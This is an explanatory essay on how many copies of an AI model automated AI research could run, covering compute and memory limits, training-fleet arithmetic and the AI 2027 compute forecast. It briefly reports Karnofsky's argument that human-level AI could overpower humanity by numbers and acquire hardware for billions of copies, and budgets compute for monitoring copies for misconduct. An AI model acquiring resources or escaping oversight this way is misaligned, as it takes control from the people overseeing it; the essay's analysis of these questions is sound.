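# How many AI copies automated AI research would run, and how much of a lab's compute they would use

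## What counts as a copy, and what limits how many can run

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do the work of improving a lab's AI models: proposing ideas, writing code, launching trial training runs and interpreting the results. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic already use their own models for part of this work. If a lab handed its research to its strongest model, how many copies of that model would run, and on how much hardware? Published estimates range from hundreds of thousands of copies to hundreds of millions. Some of that range comes from real uncertainty about chips and models, but much of it arises because estimators count different things as copies.

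### Sessions, sets of weights, and workers

A large language model consists of weights (also called parameters), which are numbers, often a trillion or more, adjusted during training. To run the model, a server loads the weights into the memory of AI chips and does arithmetic with them. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It produces one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the text that determines the next.

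A *concurrent copy* is one running session of the model with its own context, which is the text the session has read and written so far. Li and Bye (2026) use the same unit in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They define an "agent" as one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. Sessions working on unrelated problems can share the same weights because the weights do not change while the model runs.

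A *weight replica* is one full set of those weights in chip memory. It usually occupies several chips, since a frontier model is too large for one. Each replica can serve hundreds of concurrent copies, so a lab with a million concurrent copies might have only thousands of replicas.

A *human-equivalent worker* is the amount of AI work that an estimator judges equal to one person's working day, on tasks the AI can do. Converting copies to workers takes further assumptions, the easiest of which concerns hours. A copy can run for all 168 hours of the week and a full-time employee works about 40, which gives a factor of 4.2. Li and Bye use about this rate when they match 1.9 billion concurrent agents, running an efficient open model, to the working hours of 8 billion full-time workers. They note that this compares only hours, and that agents can also work much faster than people, at a quality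 that varies. An estimator who thinks a copy does ten times a person's work in an hour would multiply by 42, while one who thinks nine tenths of the output is useless would multiply by 0.42. Their worker counts would differ a hundredfold even if they agreed completely about the hardware.

### The compute limit

Two physical limits determine how many copies a given set of chips can run at once. The first is how fast the chips do arithmetic, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. A FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition for every weight in use, or about two FLOP per weight.

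The words "in use" matter, because many current models are mixtures of experts: they divide most of their weights into blocks and send each token through only a few. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary*, from a chip research firm, defines active parameters as the weights that such a model actually uses for each token, a small slice of the total. The compute limit is then:

tokens per second = FLOP per second × utilization / (2 × active parameters)

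Utilization is the share of the chips' advertised speed that the system reaches in practice. The formula leaves out attention, the step in which each token draws on the earlier context. This work grows with the length of the context, so the formula somewhat underestimates the compute needed for sessions with long histories.

As an invented example with round numbers, suppose a server has a peak speed of 60 million billion FLOP per second and reaches half of that, and the model has 100 billion active parameters. The formula then gives 150,000 tokens per second. If each copy needs about 33 tokens per second, the server can do enough arithmetic for about 4,500 copies.

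Estimates of this kind often start from a lab's hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing power. For example, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch counts as 2 million H100-equivalents. The unit works well for the compute limit, since twice the H100-equivalents means twice the arithmetic, but it works badly for the other limit.

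### The memory limit

To produce a token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory. If they did this for one copy at a time, their arithmetic units would be idle most of the time. Servers therefore group concurrent copies into a batch, so the chips read the weights once per step and produce one token for every copy.

Each copy also has cached state (engineers call it the KV cache): stored keys and values that represent its context, so that the model need not process the whole text again for every new token. The weights serve everyone in the batch, but each copy's cached state serves only that copy, and the chips must read all of it at every step. This gives the memory limit:

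steps per second = memory bandwidth / (weights + cached state read per step)

Bandwidth here is the rate at which data moves from memory to the arithmetic units. The weights in this formula are nearly all the weights, and not just the active parameters, because the tokens in a large batch go through different experts and between them touch almost every block. (A small batch can leave some experts unread, and then runs a bit faster than the formula implies.)

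A rack's speed is limited by memory traffic or arithmetic, whichever takes longer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 GB and the rack's memory bandwidth is 576 TB per second, so reading the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. With a context of about 8,500 tokens, each user's cached state adds about 265 MiB to each reading. Over a 1,000-token answer, memory traffic takes 869 milliseconds plus half a millisecond per user. The arithmetic, including the initial processing of an 8,000-token request, takes 1.5 milliseconds per user. The two times are equal at about 870 users. Up to that point, adding users raises the rack's total output because they share the time spent reading the weights. Beyond it, adding users slows everyone's answers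 without raising total output.

The crossover depends heavily on context length. When Epoch AI lengthened the requests to 25,000 tokens, the crossover fell from 869 users to 130. Longer requests also reduce total output. Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025, running the same model, would produce 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000-token requests and 500 million with 128,000-token requests, a fortyfold difference.

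### Number against speed

The memory limit also means choosing between many slow copies and fewer fast ones. Say the invented server from earlier has 3 TB of memory and a bandwidth of 100 TB per second. The model's weights take up 1 TB, which leaves 2 TB, enough for 200 copies with 10 GB of cached state each.

| Concurrent copies | Data read per step | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, total |
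|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 TB | 99 | 99 |
| 20 | 1.2 TB | 83 | 1,667 |
| 100 | 2 TB | 50 | 5,000 |
| 200 | 3 TB | 33 | 6,667 |

Going from 200 copies to 20 makes each copy two and a half times as fast but cuts total output by three quarters. Going from 20 copies to one adds very little speed, because reading the weights already takes most of each step. Longer contexts reduce the number of copies that fit on a server but don't change how fast each one runs when the server is full. If each copy had 20 GB of cached state, only 100 would fit, and each would still run at 33 tokens per second because the chips would still have to read 3 TB per step.

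A lab that wanted 200 copies at the higher speed could run 20 on each of ten such servers. It would then have ten replicas of the weights instead of one, with the same number of concurrent copies. The number of replicas matters for theft because each is a complete set of the weights that a thief could steal, while another session on a replica already in memory adds no new set. More replicas, on more machines and at more sites, with more people and programs connected to them, also give an attacker more ways in.

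The invented speed of 33 tokens per second for 200 copies is a reasonable guess, because two corrections to it roughly cancel. Epoch AI compared its theoretical model with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a closely related model, and found that real systems reached about 65% of the advertised arithmetic speed but only 30% of the advertised bandwidth (the bandwidth figure also reflects time the chips spend exchanging data). At 30%, the 200 copies would run at 10 tokens per second. But most providers probably use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one step. Epoch AI estimates that this makes generation about three times faster for a fixed batch, as long as memory is the bottleneck.

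Measurements show the same tradeoff. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) recounts a November 2026 result from MLCommons, the consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, for Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack. With 1,536 requests at once, each received 31.9 tokens per second, compared with 160.9 when there were only five. The rack produced about sixty times as many tokens in total with 1,536 requests, but the slowest tenth of requests took more than nine seconds to produce a first token, compared with about 0.2 seconds with five.

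Spreading one replica over more chips also speeds it up, because each chip has a smaller share of the weights to read. But the chips must exchange intermediate results for every token, which takes time that extra chips cannot remove. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, modelled the limits from arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and network delay, and searched for the batch size and division of work that gave the fastest speed at each cost per token. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, *Inference economics of language models*, the time per token rises with the square root of model size and falls with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so a model four times as large would take twice as long per token, and memory eight times as fast would halve the time.

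A number of copies means little without a speed. Some benchmarks now specify one. The testing firm Artificial Analysis describes an example, AA-AgentPerf, on its *All articles* page. It replays real coding-agent sessions and measures how many agents a system can sustain at once per megawatt of power, at a set output speed and a set wait for the first token.

### What a research session looks like to the server

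Chat requests are short, and research agents read far more than they write. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* describes 393 sessions of Claude Code, all from users who had opted in. The median request contained 142,000 input tokens and drew 444 output tokens, and 44% of the sessions started subagents, additional sessions that handle part of the task. These are coding sessions, and automated research might differ, but they are probably the closest public evidence of what a research copy would demand. If cached state grows in proportion to context, as it does in Epoch AI's formula, a 142,000-token context in Kimi K2.6 would need about 4.6 GB. The 10 GB of the invented example is therefore a plausible size for a larger model or a longer session. (Labs do not publish the designs of their closed models, so the true figure could be well off in either direction.)

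Most of each request repeats text that the model has already processed. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agent work with long contexts now dominates production traffic, and that sessions in its benchmark find more than 95% of their input in the cache. For a request with 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, the remaining 5% is about 7,100 new input tokens, or 16 for each output token. On the invented server, 200 copies that write 6,667 tokens per second could therefore add up to 107,000 new input tokens per second. Processing that many would use most of the arithmetic capacity that seemed enough for 4,500 copies. Dividing a lab's total computing power by the computation needed for output tokens alone thus overestimates the number of copies, because it ignores both the memory limit and the processing of new input.

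Copies also spend time waiting. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference* explains that a session alternates between requests to the model, running tools and idle periods. While a copy waits for a test to finish, it produces no tokens, but its cached state still has to be stored or discarded. If the server discards it, the model must process the context again. If the server keeps it in chip memory, it takes up space that a working copy could use. Moving it to cheaper storage avoids both problems. Nexithon Technologies describe a trial in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on a server with eight chips. With chip memory alone, 60% of the input processing was repeated work on text that the system had already processed. A shared store of ordinary flash memory raised output per chip-hour by a factor of 3.7. WEKA sells such storage, so this may well be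 a favorable case, but the direction of the result agrees with the arithmetic above. If copies spent half their time waiting and the server moved their cached state out of chip memory during that time, the invented server could carry about 400 open sessions, with 200 of them in the batch at any moment.

### Why FLOP alone misleads

Two chips with the same arithmetic speed can therefore support very different numbers of copies. Li (2026) introduced Epoch's Inference Performance Index for this reason in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index compares chips by how much work they can do when running models, accounting for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that chips can improve much more on this measure than in raw compute speed.

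According to Nexithon Technologies' account of the index, a GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, has 2.5 times the 8-bit arithmetic speed of an H100 but roughly 25 times its capacity for agent work. A lab with a million H100-equivalents could have a million actual H100s or 400,000 GB300s, and the GB300s would have about ten times the capacity for agent work. An estimate that assumes a fixed number of copies per H100-equivalent could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten, apart from any uncertainty about the model.

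Capacity also depends on how the chips are connected. In the index, a GB300 in a group of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, although both use the same generation of silicon. This is probably partly because the larger group leaves more memory per chip for cached state. Each chip has about 290 GB of memory. After loading a 1 TB model, a group of eight has 1.3 TB left, or about 160 GB per chip, while a group of 72 has nearly 20 TB left, or about 270 GB per chip. An eight-chip server of H100s, with 80 GB each, could not hold the model.

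Forecasts have the same problem, because the gap widens over time. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with chip sales and found that capacity for agent work grew by a factor of 4.6 while 8-bit compute grew by a factor of 2.6. A forecast that scaled the number of copies with compute would have been more than 40% too low after one year. These figures come from Epoch's modeled workloads, and the difference would be smaller for a lab whose agents used short contexts.

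### Other uses of the same hardware

Everything so far concerns how many copies a set of chips *could* run. A lab has other uses for the chips:

- Training runs for the next model. These include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. The attempts, or rollouts, are themselves output that a running model has to generate, though labs budget them as training.
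- Synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes for the training of another.
- Experiments: trial training runs and tests of research ideas, mostly at smaller scale.
- Internal inference, which is running models for the lab's own staff and research agents. The copies that do automated research fall under this heading.
- Serving customers, which brings in the revenue that pays for the chips.
- Monitoring, in which further model sessions read what the copies write and do, and flag misconduct.

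The boundaries are loose. Rollouts and research sessions put the same kind of load on a server, so a lab can move chips between them fairly easily. And a research copy uses more than its own tokens: when it launches a trial training run it draws on the compute for experiments, and if the lab monitors it, there is a second session to pay for. (Reading costs less than writing, because the model can process many input tokens in parallel, so a monitor need not double the bill.)

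Published estimates treat these competing uses differently. Li and Bye count agents by multiplying the whole projected supply of chips by the number of agents each chip can run, though for their revenue estimate they conservatively assume that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers. The AI 2027 forecast gives its research copies about 6% of one lab's compute. A figure based on all of a lab's chips is a ceiling that a lab doing research wouldn't want to reach, because the copies would have no hardware left to test their ideas on.

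## The argument that training hardware could run millions of copies

The oldest way to estimate the number of copies starts from the chips that trained the model. Training a large model takes far more computation than running it on any single task, so when training ends, the lab has enough chips that it could run a great many copies. This argument, or one close to it, is the basis for figures between 300,000 and several hundred million copies that people have quoted since 2022.

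### The arithmetic

To train a model on one token, the chips first run the model on that token, which takes about two FLOP per active parameter. They then work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Training therefore costs about six FLOP per parameter for each token, and running the finished model costs two. For a model with N active parameters that trained on D tokens in time t:

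FLOP per second during training = 6 × N × D / t

tokens per second when running the model = (6 × N × D / t) / (2 × N) = 3 × D / t

The estimated number of copies doesn't depend on the model's parameter count. A model twice as large takes twice as much compute to run, but the lab also needed twice as much hardware to train it on the same number of tokens in the same time. So an outsider can estimate how many copies the training hardware could run from the number of training tokens and the length of the training run, without knowing anything about the chips.

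OpenAI has not published the number of training tokens or the training time for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, but outsiders have estimated roughly 13 trillion tokens and 90 days. That is about 1.7 million tokens per second. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model, so the same hardware could run GPT-4 at about 5 million tokens per second. At ten tokens per second for each copy, that is enough for 500,000 copies.

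### Four estimates and their units

Holden Karnofsky made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes about whether AI with merely human abilities could overpower humanity by numbers alone. He assumed that training such a system takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Karnofsky expresses this as "several hundred million copies for about a year each". The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the same chips could run about 300 million copies at once. If it took four months, they could run about 900 million at once, but would use up the same amount of computation in four months.

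The 10¹⁴ figure comes from comparisons with the human brain. It is a tenth of the central estimate in Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors" for AI, which Karnofsky drew on. He notes that the report's full set of central assumptions would give even more copies, since training would also take more computation. His estimate can be put into the formula above by treating one copy as a language model that writes ten tokens per second. At that speed, 10¹⁴ FLOP per second corresponds to 5 trillion active parameters, and using 10³⁰ FLOP to train that model would require about 33 quadrillion tokens, some 2,500 times GPT-4's 13 trillion. The larger amount of training data accounts for most of the difference between hundreds of thousands of copies and hundreds of millions.

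The often-quoted figure of 300,000 copies of GPT-4 comes from Tom Davidson, then a senior research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He gave the figure in the Future of Life Institute interview *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023), and the footnotes of the Planned Obsolescence blog post *Continuous doesn't mean slow* show the calculation. Davidson took an estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's training and assumed that training lasted four months, which implies about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. He then inferred that each token takes 10¹² FLOP, using the "Chinchilla" scaling law, the usual rule for dividing training compute between model size and data, which recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. The training hardware could therefore process 3 million tokens per second, or 300,000 tasks at ten tokens per second each.

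These copies run concurrently and share weights, because, as Davidson points out, the chips would not have enough memory for 300,000 separate sets. In the Future of Life Institute interview he said ten *words* per second, which is about 13 tokens and would reduce the count to about 225,000, but the difference matters little to the argument. To convert copies into researchers, he separately assumes that each token a future model processes does as much for AI research as a tenth of a second of thought by an average OpenAI researcher, so ten tokens per second equal one researcher. GPT-4 did not meet that standard, so 300,000 copies of it would not have matched the work of 300,000 researchers.

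Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached 100 million human-equivalents by a different route in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He started with the tens of millions of A100-equivalents he expected for 2027 (the A100 is the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100), each renting for about a dollar an hour. He used OpenAI's prices to convert that money into tokens. GPT-4 Turbo cost 3 cents per 1,000 tokens, so a dollar bought about 33,000. With about 30 million chips, this comes to a trillion tokens per hour. He assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens per minute, or 6,000 per hour, which gives roughly 200 million human-equivalents. Setting aside half the chips for experiments left 100 million.

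So this figure counts workers, and it allots each one 100 tokens per minute, or about 1.7 per second, a sixth of Davidson's ten. At Davidson's rate, half of Aschenbrenner's fleet would run about 14 million copies. Aschenbrenner's method is more cautious than Davidson's about how many tokens each chip can produce. His prices imply about nine tokens per second from each A100, whereas the chip's advertised arithmetic speed would allow about 300 if each token took Davidson's 10¹² FLOP. The price-based estimate is much lower because prices also reflect memory limits, idle chips and the seller's profit, which a pure FLOP calculation leaves out.

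Aschenbrenner also says that the lab could run a million copies at about 100 times human speed instead. He relies on a rule from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, by which k³ copies can give way to a single copy that runs k² times as fast, and he sets k to 5 and the starting speed to five times human speed. Here he seems to mix his units. If each copy already works at five times human speed, 100 million human-equivalents are only 20 million copies, and dividing by 5³ leaves 160,000 fast ones. (This doesn't do much damage to his larger argument, since he expects the automated researchers to find further speedups quickly.)

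Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, coined the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeats the definition from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. By this definition, the resources that trained the model can run "millions of instances" of it, which matches projected cluster sizes for about 2027, and the model works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He gives no calculation for the number of instances. To support the speed figure, the 2024 essay notes that models write a page of text in perhaps 20 seconds, or around 30 tokens per second. By the formula, hardware that can run a million copies at that speed must have trained the model on about 78 trillion tokens in 90 days, six times the estimate for GPT-4. That seems well within reach for a 2027 model, though several million copies would require several times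 as many tokens.

In the 2026 essay, Amodei also asks the reader to imagine "say, 50 million people", each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He uses that number in a thought experiment about national security and does not derive it from the number of instances. A million copies at 10 to 100 times human speed would do the work of 10 to 100 million people who never stopped working, so 50 million is at least consistent with his definition.

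### Training speed and serving speed

The formula assumes that the chips reach the same share of their advertised arithmetic speed when serving a model as when training it. In training, the chips can process all the tokens of a text in parallel, so arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, whereas serving is often limited by memory.

For the GPT-4 of Davidson's calculation, this matters less than one might expect. Suppose the fleet consisted of A100s that each reached a third of their advertised 312 trillion FLOP per second. Davidson's 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would take about 29,000 of them, with 80 GB of memory each. If every weight replica occupied 32 chips, there would be about 900 replicas of 1 TB each, and the rest of the memory would leave 4.7 GB of cached state for each of the 300,000 copies. An A100 needs 40 milliseconds to read its whole memory at the advertised bandwidth, which allows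 25 tokens per second per copy. Ten tokens per second would therefore take 40% of the advertised bandwidth, compared with the 30% or so that Epoch AI found in real systems. So 300,000 is somewhat optimistic, but it has about the right number of digits, provided the contexts are short enough to fit. (Older models generally needed more cached state per token than recent ones.)

The assumption is much less accurate for a recent design. The invented server of the previous section has enough arithmetic capacity for 150,000 output tokens per second, but memory limits it to 6,667, about 22 times fewer. That server does about eight times as much arithmetic per byte of memory as the A100 fleet, and its model, a mixture of experts, needs only a fifth as much arithmetic per token. Both differences raise the FLOP-based estimate without making room for more copies. If the formula gave 5 million tokens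 per second for a fleet of these servers, the fleet would actually generate about 220,000, enough for 22,000 copies at ten tokens per second each.

Reading also reduces the number of copies, because the formula counts every token the model processes, including new input. The coding sessions described earlier had 16 new input tokens for each output token. At that ratio, 5 million tokens per second would include only about 290,000 output tokens, enough for 29,000 copies each writing ten tokens per second. This correction should not be multiplied by the one for memory, because reading mostly uses arithmetic capacity that writing leaves idle. But either correction alone reduces 500,000 copies to tens of thousands.

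Ten written tokens per second may be too demanding a standard for a research worker. People type about 50 words a minute, which is a little over one token per second, and read about 240, which is about five. Enough output for 22,000 copies at ten tokens per second is enough for about 130,000 workers at Aschenbrenner's 1.7. These standards are all guesses, and the choice among them changes the answer by a factor of six to nine.

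### What reinforcement learning changes

The ratio of six to two applies to training on existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates the rollouts it learns from. Generating a token takes two FLOP per parameter and training on it takes six, for a total of eight. If the lab trains on only a tenth of the rollouts, the average falls to 2.6 FLOP per parameter for each generated token. So for reinforcement learning, the factor of 3 in the formula could be anything between 1 and 4, depending on what share of the rollouts the lab trains on.

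That correction is small compared with the change in the time t. Generating rollouts is subject to the same memory limit as generating any other text, so a month of reinforcement learning can get through far fewer tokens than a month of training on text. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* notes that slow rollouts on older hardware reduce the number of training steps that fit into a few months. Dividing a training run's total FLOP by its length therefore gives a lower average speed than the chips could reach, and applying the text-training speed to the whole fleet gives too many copies.

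Reinforcement learning offers a better way to make the estimate, at least for someone inside a lab. A fleet that is generating rollouts is already running copies, often on long tasks with tools, which is close to what automated researchers would do. As an invented example, suppose a fleet trains a model on 13 trillion tokens of text and then spends 30 days on reinforcement learning. In those 30 days the model writes a trillion tokens, using two thirds of the chips. That is about 390,000 tokens per second, so the whole fleet could write about 580,000. At ten tokens per second each, that is enough for 58,000 copies, while the formula gives 500,000 for the same chips. Labs don't publish how many rollout tokens they generate, or what share of training compute goes to reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't yet do this calculation with real numbers.

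### Later models and larger fleets

Even if the formula is right for one model, applying it to later models requires an assumption about how compute per token will change as training runs grow. Davidson assumed that GPT-5 would have ten times the parameters of GPT-4 and ten times the data, and that GPT-6 would scale up by the same amount again. Training compute then grows a hundredfold each time and compute per token tenfold, so the number of copies also grows tenfold, to 3 million with GPT-5 and 30 million with GPT-6. (These were hypothetical models; OpenAI has not published the sizes of the real ones.) Aschenbrenner assumed that compute per token would stay about the same. He observed that GPT-4 cost less in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release, and argued that better algorithms would roughly cancel the effect of larger models.

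The choice has enormous consequences. Take a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days, which is about 7,000 times the compute that Davidson assumed for GPT-4. The fleet then delivers 2.3 × 10²² FLOP per second, and everything depends on the cost per token:

| Assumption about cost per token | Tokens per second | Copies at 10 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Grows as fast as training compute, with GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens | 104,000 | 10,000 |
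| Grows as fast as training compute, with GPT-4's 13 trillion training tokens | 4.5 million | 450,000 |
| Grows with the square root of training compute (Chinchilla) | 280 million | 28 million |
| Stays at 10¹² FLOP, as in Davidson's GPT-4 | 23 billion | 2.3 billion |

The two smallest results follow from holding the amount of training data fixed. If a lab put all its extra compute into a larger model, the fleet and the compute needed per token would grow together and the number of copies would never change, but labs have not done this. For the largest result, a model that uses 10¹² FLOP per token would have to train on 67 quadrillion tokens to use up 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Nobody has that much text, so the lab would have to spend the extra compute on something else, such as reinforcement learning, or train a large model and then compress it into one that uses less compute per token. Labs do both,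 which makes Aschenbrenner's assumption less strange than it looks in the table, although the formula is weakest for reinforcement learning.

Two methods that avoid the training formula give results close to the Chinchilla one. The first allots each copy 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a common estimate for the human brain, which makes 23 million copies. The second is based on the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* projected enough manufacturing capacity for about 100 million H100-equivalents for training by 2030, with a range of 20 to 400 million. If an H100 generates 250 tokens per second with a model like GPT-4, a rate that allows for memory limits, and a 2030 model with a hundred times as many parameters runs at a hundredth of the speed, those chips could run 25 million copies, or between 5 and 100 million over Epoch AI's range. The agreement is partly luck, because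 the assumptions are largely unrelated and each could be off by a factor of ten.

All of these counts also depend on a token from the model being worth as much as a token of human thought. If the model needs a hundred tokens of trial and error for each one a person would need, 28 million copies would do the work of 280,000 people. Some labs' models now use many tokens to reason before they answer. If the first model able to do a researcher's job needs to reason at great length, its copies will at first do the work of fewer people than their number suggests.

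### Whether the training fleet is the right fleet

A lab may have more or fewer chips for running copies than it used to train the model. If it immediately starts training a successor, the training chips will be busy. But a lab that splits its compute about evenly between training and running models has a second fleet of similar size, already serving customers, and could move some of it to research. With an even split, a reasonable estimate of the compute available for running models is one training fleet's worth while training continues, and twice that if training stops.

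The more serious objection is that a lab could rent more hardware. Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that AI systems that do human-level work can earn money to buy or rent more hardware, which could quickly lead to a population of billions. A company whose model could do any remote job would get more revenue from a cloud provider's chips than any ordinary customer could, so it could outbid them all and spend the proceeds on still more chips. If two companies had such models, they would bid against each other, but the chips would run AI workers whoever won. On this view, the relevant hardware is most of the world's supply, and in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky how AI could take over the world* Karnofsky discusses tens or hundreds of billions of copies on that basis. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's page *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* similarly complains that Amodei appears to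 keep the number of AIs at about a million for five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, even though hardware and energy could grow enormously in that time.

The case for counting only the training fleet is that rivals will compete for outside chips, that long contracts already tie up many of them, and that a government (or a company worried about theft) might refuse to run the model on machines it doesn't control. Competition is the weakest reason, because it affects which company gets the chips, not how many of them run AI. The other two mostly delay the use of outside chips, since contracts expire and customers eventually learn how to use a new kind of worker. The training fleet is therefore probably a good guide to the number of copies in the first months after a lab has such a model, but a poor one after that.

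For automated research, though, those first months may matter most. The renting argument also depends on copies earning the money for more chips. Those copies would be working for customers, and a lab would have to pay for its research copies out of the remaining revenue.

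## The AI 2027 forecast: hundreds of thousands of copies on 6% of compute

The number of copies that a training fleet could run is a poor guide to how many a lab would choose to run. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional lab called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027, and it gives the number of copies of the lab's best model doing that research at several points. Dean (2025) derived these figures in a supplement, *Compute Forecast*, by projecting the world's stock of AI chips, estimating the leading lab's share, guessing that 6% of that share would run research copies, and calculating how many copies those chips could run. The result is 300,000 concurrent copies in early 2027, each writing 230 tokens per second, and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second by the end of the year.

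Dean labels each part of this chain by how well evidence supports it. The projections of chip production and of who uses the chips are "uncertain but informed", while the division of the lab's compute among its uses is "a best guess not an informed forecast". Dean also labels the serving calculation "informed", but it uses the guessed 6% and assumes a chip and a model that nobody had built. Dean's summary says that this part also depends heavily on the scenario's rapid progress. The estimated number of copies can't be more reliable than the 6%, since a lab that used 3% would run half as many at the same speed.

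### The world's chips and one lab's share

Dean estimated that the world had AI chips equivalent to 10 million H100s in March 2025 and expected the total to reach 100 million by December 2027, growing about 2.25 times a year. That rate combines a yearly increase of about 1.35 times in the computation chips deliver per unit of silicon with the increase of about 1.65 times a year that Dean expected in the amount of silicon made into AI chips.

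The 1.65 figure is based on two bottlenecks in chip production. One is high-bandwidth memory, and the other is advanced packaging, the process that connects this memory to the processor. Dean expected raw capacity for both to double every year, then divided that growth by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make. The supply of silicon wafers was not a bottleneck, because AI chips took up at most 3% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, in 2023.

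The second step is to estimate the leading lab's share of the world's AI compute. Dean used OpenAI as the example, with about 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, or 5% of the world's total. Growing revenue would let the leading labs outbid other users, and the largest two or three would each have 15–20% by the end of 2027. The leading lab's share would grow by a factor of 1.5 a year and the world's total by a factor of 2.25, so the lab's compute would grow by a factor of 3.4 a year.

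### Dividing the lab's compute

The best guess begins with how OpenBrain would use this hardware:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average compute, H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 1M | 4M | 7M | 9M | 12M | 15M |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 27% | 22% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
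| Research automation | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |

"Research automation" is the compute that runs the research copies. Its share of the lab's compute grows sixfold while the lab's total compute grows sixtyfold, so the compute running the copies grows about 360 times, from 2,500 to 900,000 H100-equivalents. Dean held the share at 6% in 2027 because running more copies would take compute from the experiments the copies needed to run.

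The 1% for 2024 has only a loose basis. To check it, Dean supposed that 1,000 H100s, or 0.4% of the fleet, ran models for OpenAI's staff throughout the year. Those chips would supply 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 8-bit precision. Dean took that to be enough for a model with 2 trillion parameters to generate 250 billion tokens, or about 800,000 per employee per day, and judged that reasonable. But such a model needs about 4 × 10¹² FLOP per token, so the same compute should produce 5 trillion tokens, twenty times as many. Memory limits could explain some of the gap, but Dean doesn't mention allowing for them. The check therefore doesn't rule out a share much smaller than 1%.

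The monitoring estimate has a similar problem. Dean assumed that a monitor using a tenth as much compute per token as the model it monitors would read about half of the tokens, so monitoring would use a twentieth as much compute as serving customers and running research copies combined. That gives about 1% for the last quarter of 2027, but the table lists 4%. Dean may have meant the later figures to cover experiments and synthetic data too, which would bring the result close to 4%.

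The 6% also leaves out the copies that generate synthetic data and rollouts. In the first quarter of 2027, synthetic data alone gets 4.5 times as much compute as the research copies. If that work used the same model on equally good hardware, it would add about 1.35 million concurrent copies to the 300,000, though the added copies would not be directing research.

### Serving copies from 1,000 chips

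To estimate how many copies the compute could run, Dean assumed a specialized inference chip, the "2027-IC", that the leading lab would design with help from its own AI. Each chip would have the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s and the memory bandwidth of 200, at 720 TB per second. It would hold 17.8 TB of memory and cost $600,000. It would also have the silicon area of 60 H100s, so the word "chip" is slightly misleading. The closest existing equivalent is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300s, which has 20.7 TB of memory and a bandwidth of 576 TB per second, according to Epoch AI.

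The model is also hypothetical. Dean started from an estimate that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, has 200 billion active parameters, and expected the leading lab to train a model on about 1,000 times GPT-4's compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, parameters grow with the square root of training compute, which gives 6.3 trillion. Dean rounded this up to 10 trillion "dense-equivalent" parameters, meaning that the model takes as much compute to run as one that uses all 10 trillion parameters for every token, whatever its design.

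Dean then worked out two extremes for 1,000 of these chips. For as many copies as possible, each chip holds its own weight replica:

1. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights take up 5 TB.
2. Setting aside another 1.8 TB for miscellaneous uses leaves 11 TB for cached state.
3. With an average context of 20,000 tokens, each copy needs 25 GB, so one chip holds 440 copies and 1,000 chips hold 440,000.
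4. Every step reads the weights and all the cached state, 16 TB in total. At 720 TB per second, the chip completes 45 steps per second, so each copy writes 45 tokens per second.

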